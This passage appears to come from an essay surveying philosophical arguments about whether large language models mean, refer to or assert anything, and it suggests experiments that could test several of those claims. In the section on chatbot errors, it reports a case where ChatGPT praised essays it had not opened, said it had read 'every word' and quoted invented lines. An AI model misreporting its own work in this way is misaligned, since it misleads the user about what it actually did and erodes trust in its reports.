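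The cognitive scientists Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy reply that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument works only for a narrow class of expressions, and warn against extending it to reference in models as a whole. Names like "Peano" are the easiest case because they usually refer to the same thing each time they are used. But "that one" refers to different things in different situations, so the history of the words can't determine what it refers to.

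New names are also difficult to explain. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries and photocopiers, which pass on the meaning of what people wrote without having intentions. But models seem to invent names, for example for parts of pictures they draw with typed characters, and a new name has no existing meaning to pass on. They answer that if beliefs and intentions best explain a model's behaviour, the model has them. That explains how new names get their meaning, but it relies on the intentions that the comparison with photocopiers was supposed to avoid.

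### What chatbots get wrong

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots' output is meaningful but deny that meaning requires the right intention. They begin with a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not opened. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it said it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. We can call these statements false only if we give the words their ordinary meaning, so critics of chatbots also have a reason to accept that the output means something.

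They also give cases in which a speaker's words mean something other than what the speaker intended. A doctor looks at a watch that has stopped, points at a hospital room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor doesn't know that two patients have swapped rooms. A nurse who treats the wrong patient at the wrong time can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

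This shows that a speaker's intention doesn't fully determine what their words mean, but not that words can mean something without any intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the doctor at least intended to speak English. The examples also support opposite conclusions, since we side with the speaker about the bat and with the listener about the medication.

The argument from false statements is not decisive either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can describe a hallucination as a sentence that is false on its most natural interpretation. Researchers who score factual answers would get the same error rates on either view.

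### Can a model assert anything?

Even if a model's sentences are true or false, the model itself may not be asserting them. A well-known argument that computers can make assertions compares two identical airport loudspeaker announcements, one made by an employee and one by a computer. If passengers learn the same thing from both, the argument goes, there is no reason to count only the employee's as an assertion.

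In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker takes the listener's goal into account and acts on it, a disposition Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint activity, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return. You owe someone an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for you and therefore cannot assert anything. You may still learn from it, perhaps as one animal learns from another's reliable signals.

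The weak step is inferring what a chatbot can do from what we owe it. A system could reliably take your goal into account even if rudeness couldn't hurt it. Almotahari thinks models lack the vulnerability that would make rudeness to them unfair. That is a claim about their moral standing, and a person and a model could differ in moral standing even if they wrote exactly the same words.

Almotahari also concludes that models don't know how to regulate what they state by whether it is true. Researchers could test a behavioural version of this claim by asking models questions they can't answer. Some recent models have low guessing rates, which suggests that they can often hold back a false statement. But this wouldn't satisfy Almotahari, who thinks that regulating assertions properly requires respect for the listener. The argument therefore doesn't limit what text a model can produce.

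### Bodies, stakes and new words

Birhane and McGann (2024) make testable predictions in *Large Models of What?*. They follow the enactive approach to cognitive science, which treats language as something people do together rather than something a collection of text could capture. On this view, language requires embodiment, participation and precariousness. Embodiment means that speakers have bodies and shared experiences to fall back on when words fail. Participation means that they work out meanings together as they talk. Precariousness means that they have something at stake, such as a relationship or their standing in a community.

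Birhane and McGann's main example is algospeak, the substitute words people use to get past automatic filters on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". They accept that a model might swap words when prompted, but think it unlikely that one would do so spontaneously to keep a conversation going. They also say that models cannot effectively invent new words. They suggest that models rarely ask for clarification, which people do about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation, and don't steer a conversation towards a shared goal.

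To test the claim about algospeak, researchers could put people and models in group chats where a filter blocks certain words, give no instructions about the filter, and count how often each participant finds a substitute that others adopt. To test the claim about clarification, they could send people and models the same ambiguous written requests and count the clarifying questions each asks. The 84-second figure comes from spoken conversation, so they would need a new human baseline for typing.

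Birhane and McGann's claim about new words conflicts with Lederman and Mahowald, who treat models' invention of names as a fact to explain. Birhane and McGann could answer that a name counts only if a community needs it and adopts it, which is why the test should measure adoption.

Birhane and McGann's evidence about models is also old. They describe an April 2023 conversation in which ChatGPT lost the thread, and a study in which over 90% of its 1,008 jokes were repeats of the same 25. If current models still asked few questions, training could be the reason, since developers can reward a chatbot for answering at once or for asking questions first. Better results would refute the predictions but not Birhane and McGann's view of language, because they say fluent text can never be evidence of linguistic agency.

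### Freedom from stimulus control

Carchidi argues that models are not language users because their input and programming control their output, while people's speech is free of such control. Picking tokens at random doesn't free the model, because it still has to follow a procedure that someone else set. Carchidi adds that a machine in a Turing test has no choice about taking part.

This argument seems to predict a difference in behaviour. According to Carchidi, a model will not decide to withhold a reply or start a conversation unless it has internal or external instructions to do so. Researchers could test this by leaving a chatbot running without a user message and seeing whether it writes first. But if "internal instructions" include training and software, no result could count against the claim. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave some Claude models a way to end abusive conversations,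 and Carchidi could call that an instruction.

The human side of the comparison is just as hard to test. Carchidi says that people's use of language is neither determined nor random, and may be beyond scientific explanation. So an experiment is unlikely to show that people have this freedom and models lack it. Since a transcript doesn't show what caused a remark, stimulus control doesn't limit what a model can write.

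### Following norms and answering for them

*Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2025) takes a middle position by distinguishing sensitivity to norms from responsibility for them. A system is sensitive to norms if it follows the rules of conversation and adjusts when it breaks them. In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that the question was about Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan city. A speaker who is responsible for norms also treats statements as personal commitments and can be held to them. Leighton thinks models have the sensitivity but not the responsibility, which stays with the people who develop, deploy and use them.

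Leighton also makes a claim about behaviour, that a model may reason its way to one answer to a moral dilemma and to the opposite answer in a new conversation, without trying to reconcile them. This criticism is unfair if the model has no record of the first conversation, because a person who had forgotten it would do the same. Leighton says that giving models a memory doesn't solve the problem, since a model can retrieve an old statement without treating it as a commitment.

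A fair test would give people and models records of their earlier answers, then ask a question likely to bring out a contradiction. Researchers would count how often each group noticed the conflict and explained it without being asked. If models did as well as people, Leighton's claim about models' behaviour would be wrong. Leighton could still say that models were only sensitive to the norm of consistency, so the distinction itself sets no limit on the text models can produce.

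### What "agent" can mean

In the term "minimally competent linguistic agent", the word "agent" names only a role in ordinary written exchange, and the Turing test results are good evidence that current models can fill it in short conversations. Several of these philosophers would require more before using the word:

| View | What an agent needs | Do current models qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural definition | Fitting replies in ordinary written exchange | Yes, in the short conversations tested |
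| Mandelkern and Linzen | For its words to refer, a place in a community that uses them | Probably, though this doesn't establish that models assert things |
| Lederman and Mahowald | For new names, intentions that best explain its behaviour | Possibly |
| Stone and Stojnić | Left open, since meaningful text doesn't require an agent | Left open |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Intentions that give its words meaning | No |
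| Almotahari | Respect for its listener, which the listener owes in return | No |
| Birhane and McGann | A body, participation and something at stake | No |
| Carchidi | Fitting speech that nothing causes | No |
| Leighton | Sensitivity to norms to participate, responsibility for them to be a full agent | As participants only |

Someone who holds one of the stricter views can call the model a "text generator" instead of an "agent" without changing any prediction about how well it will write.
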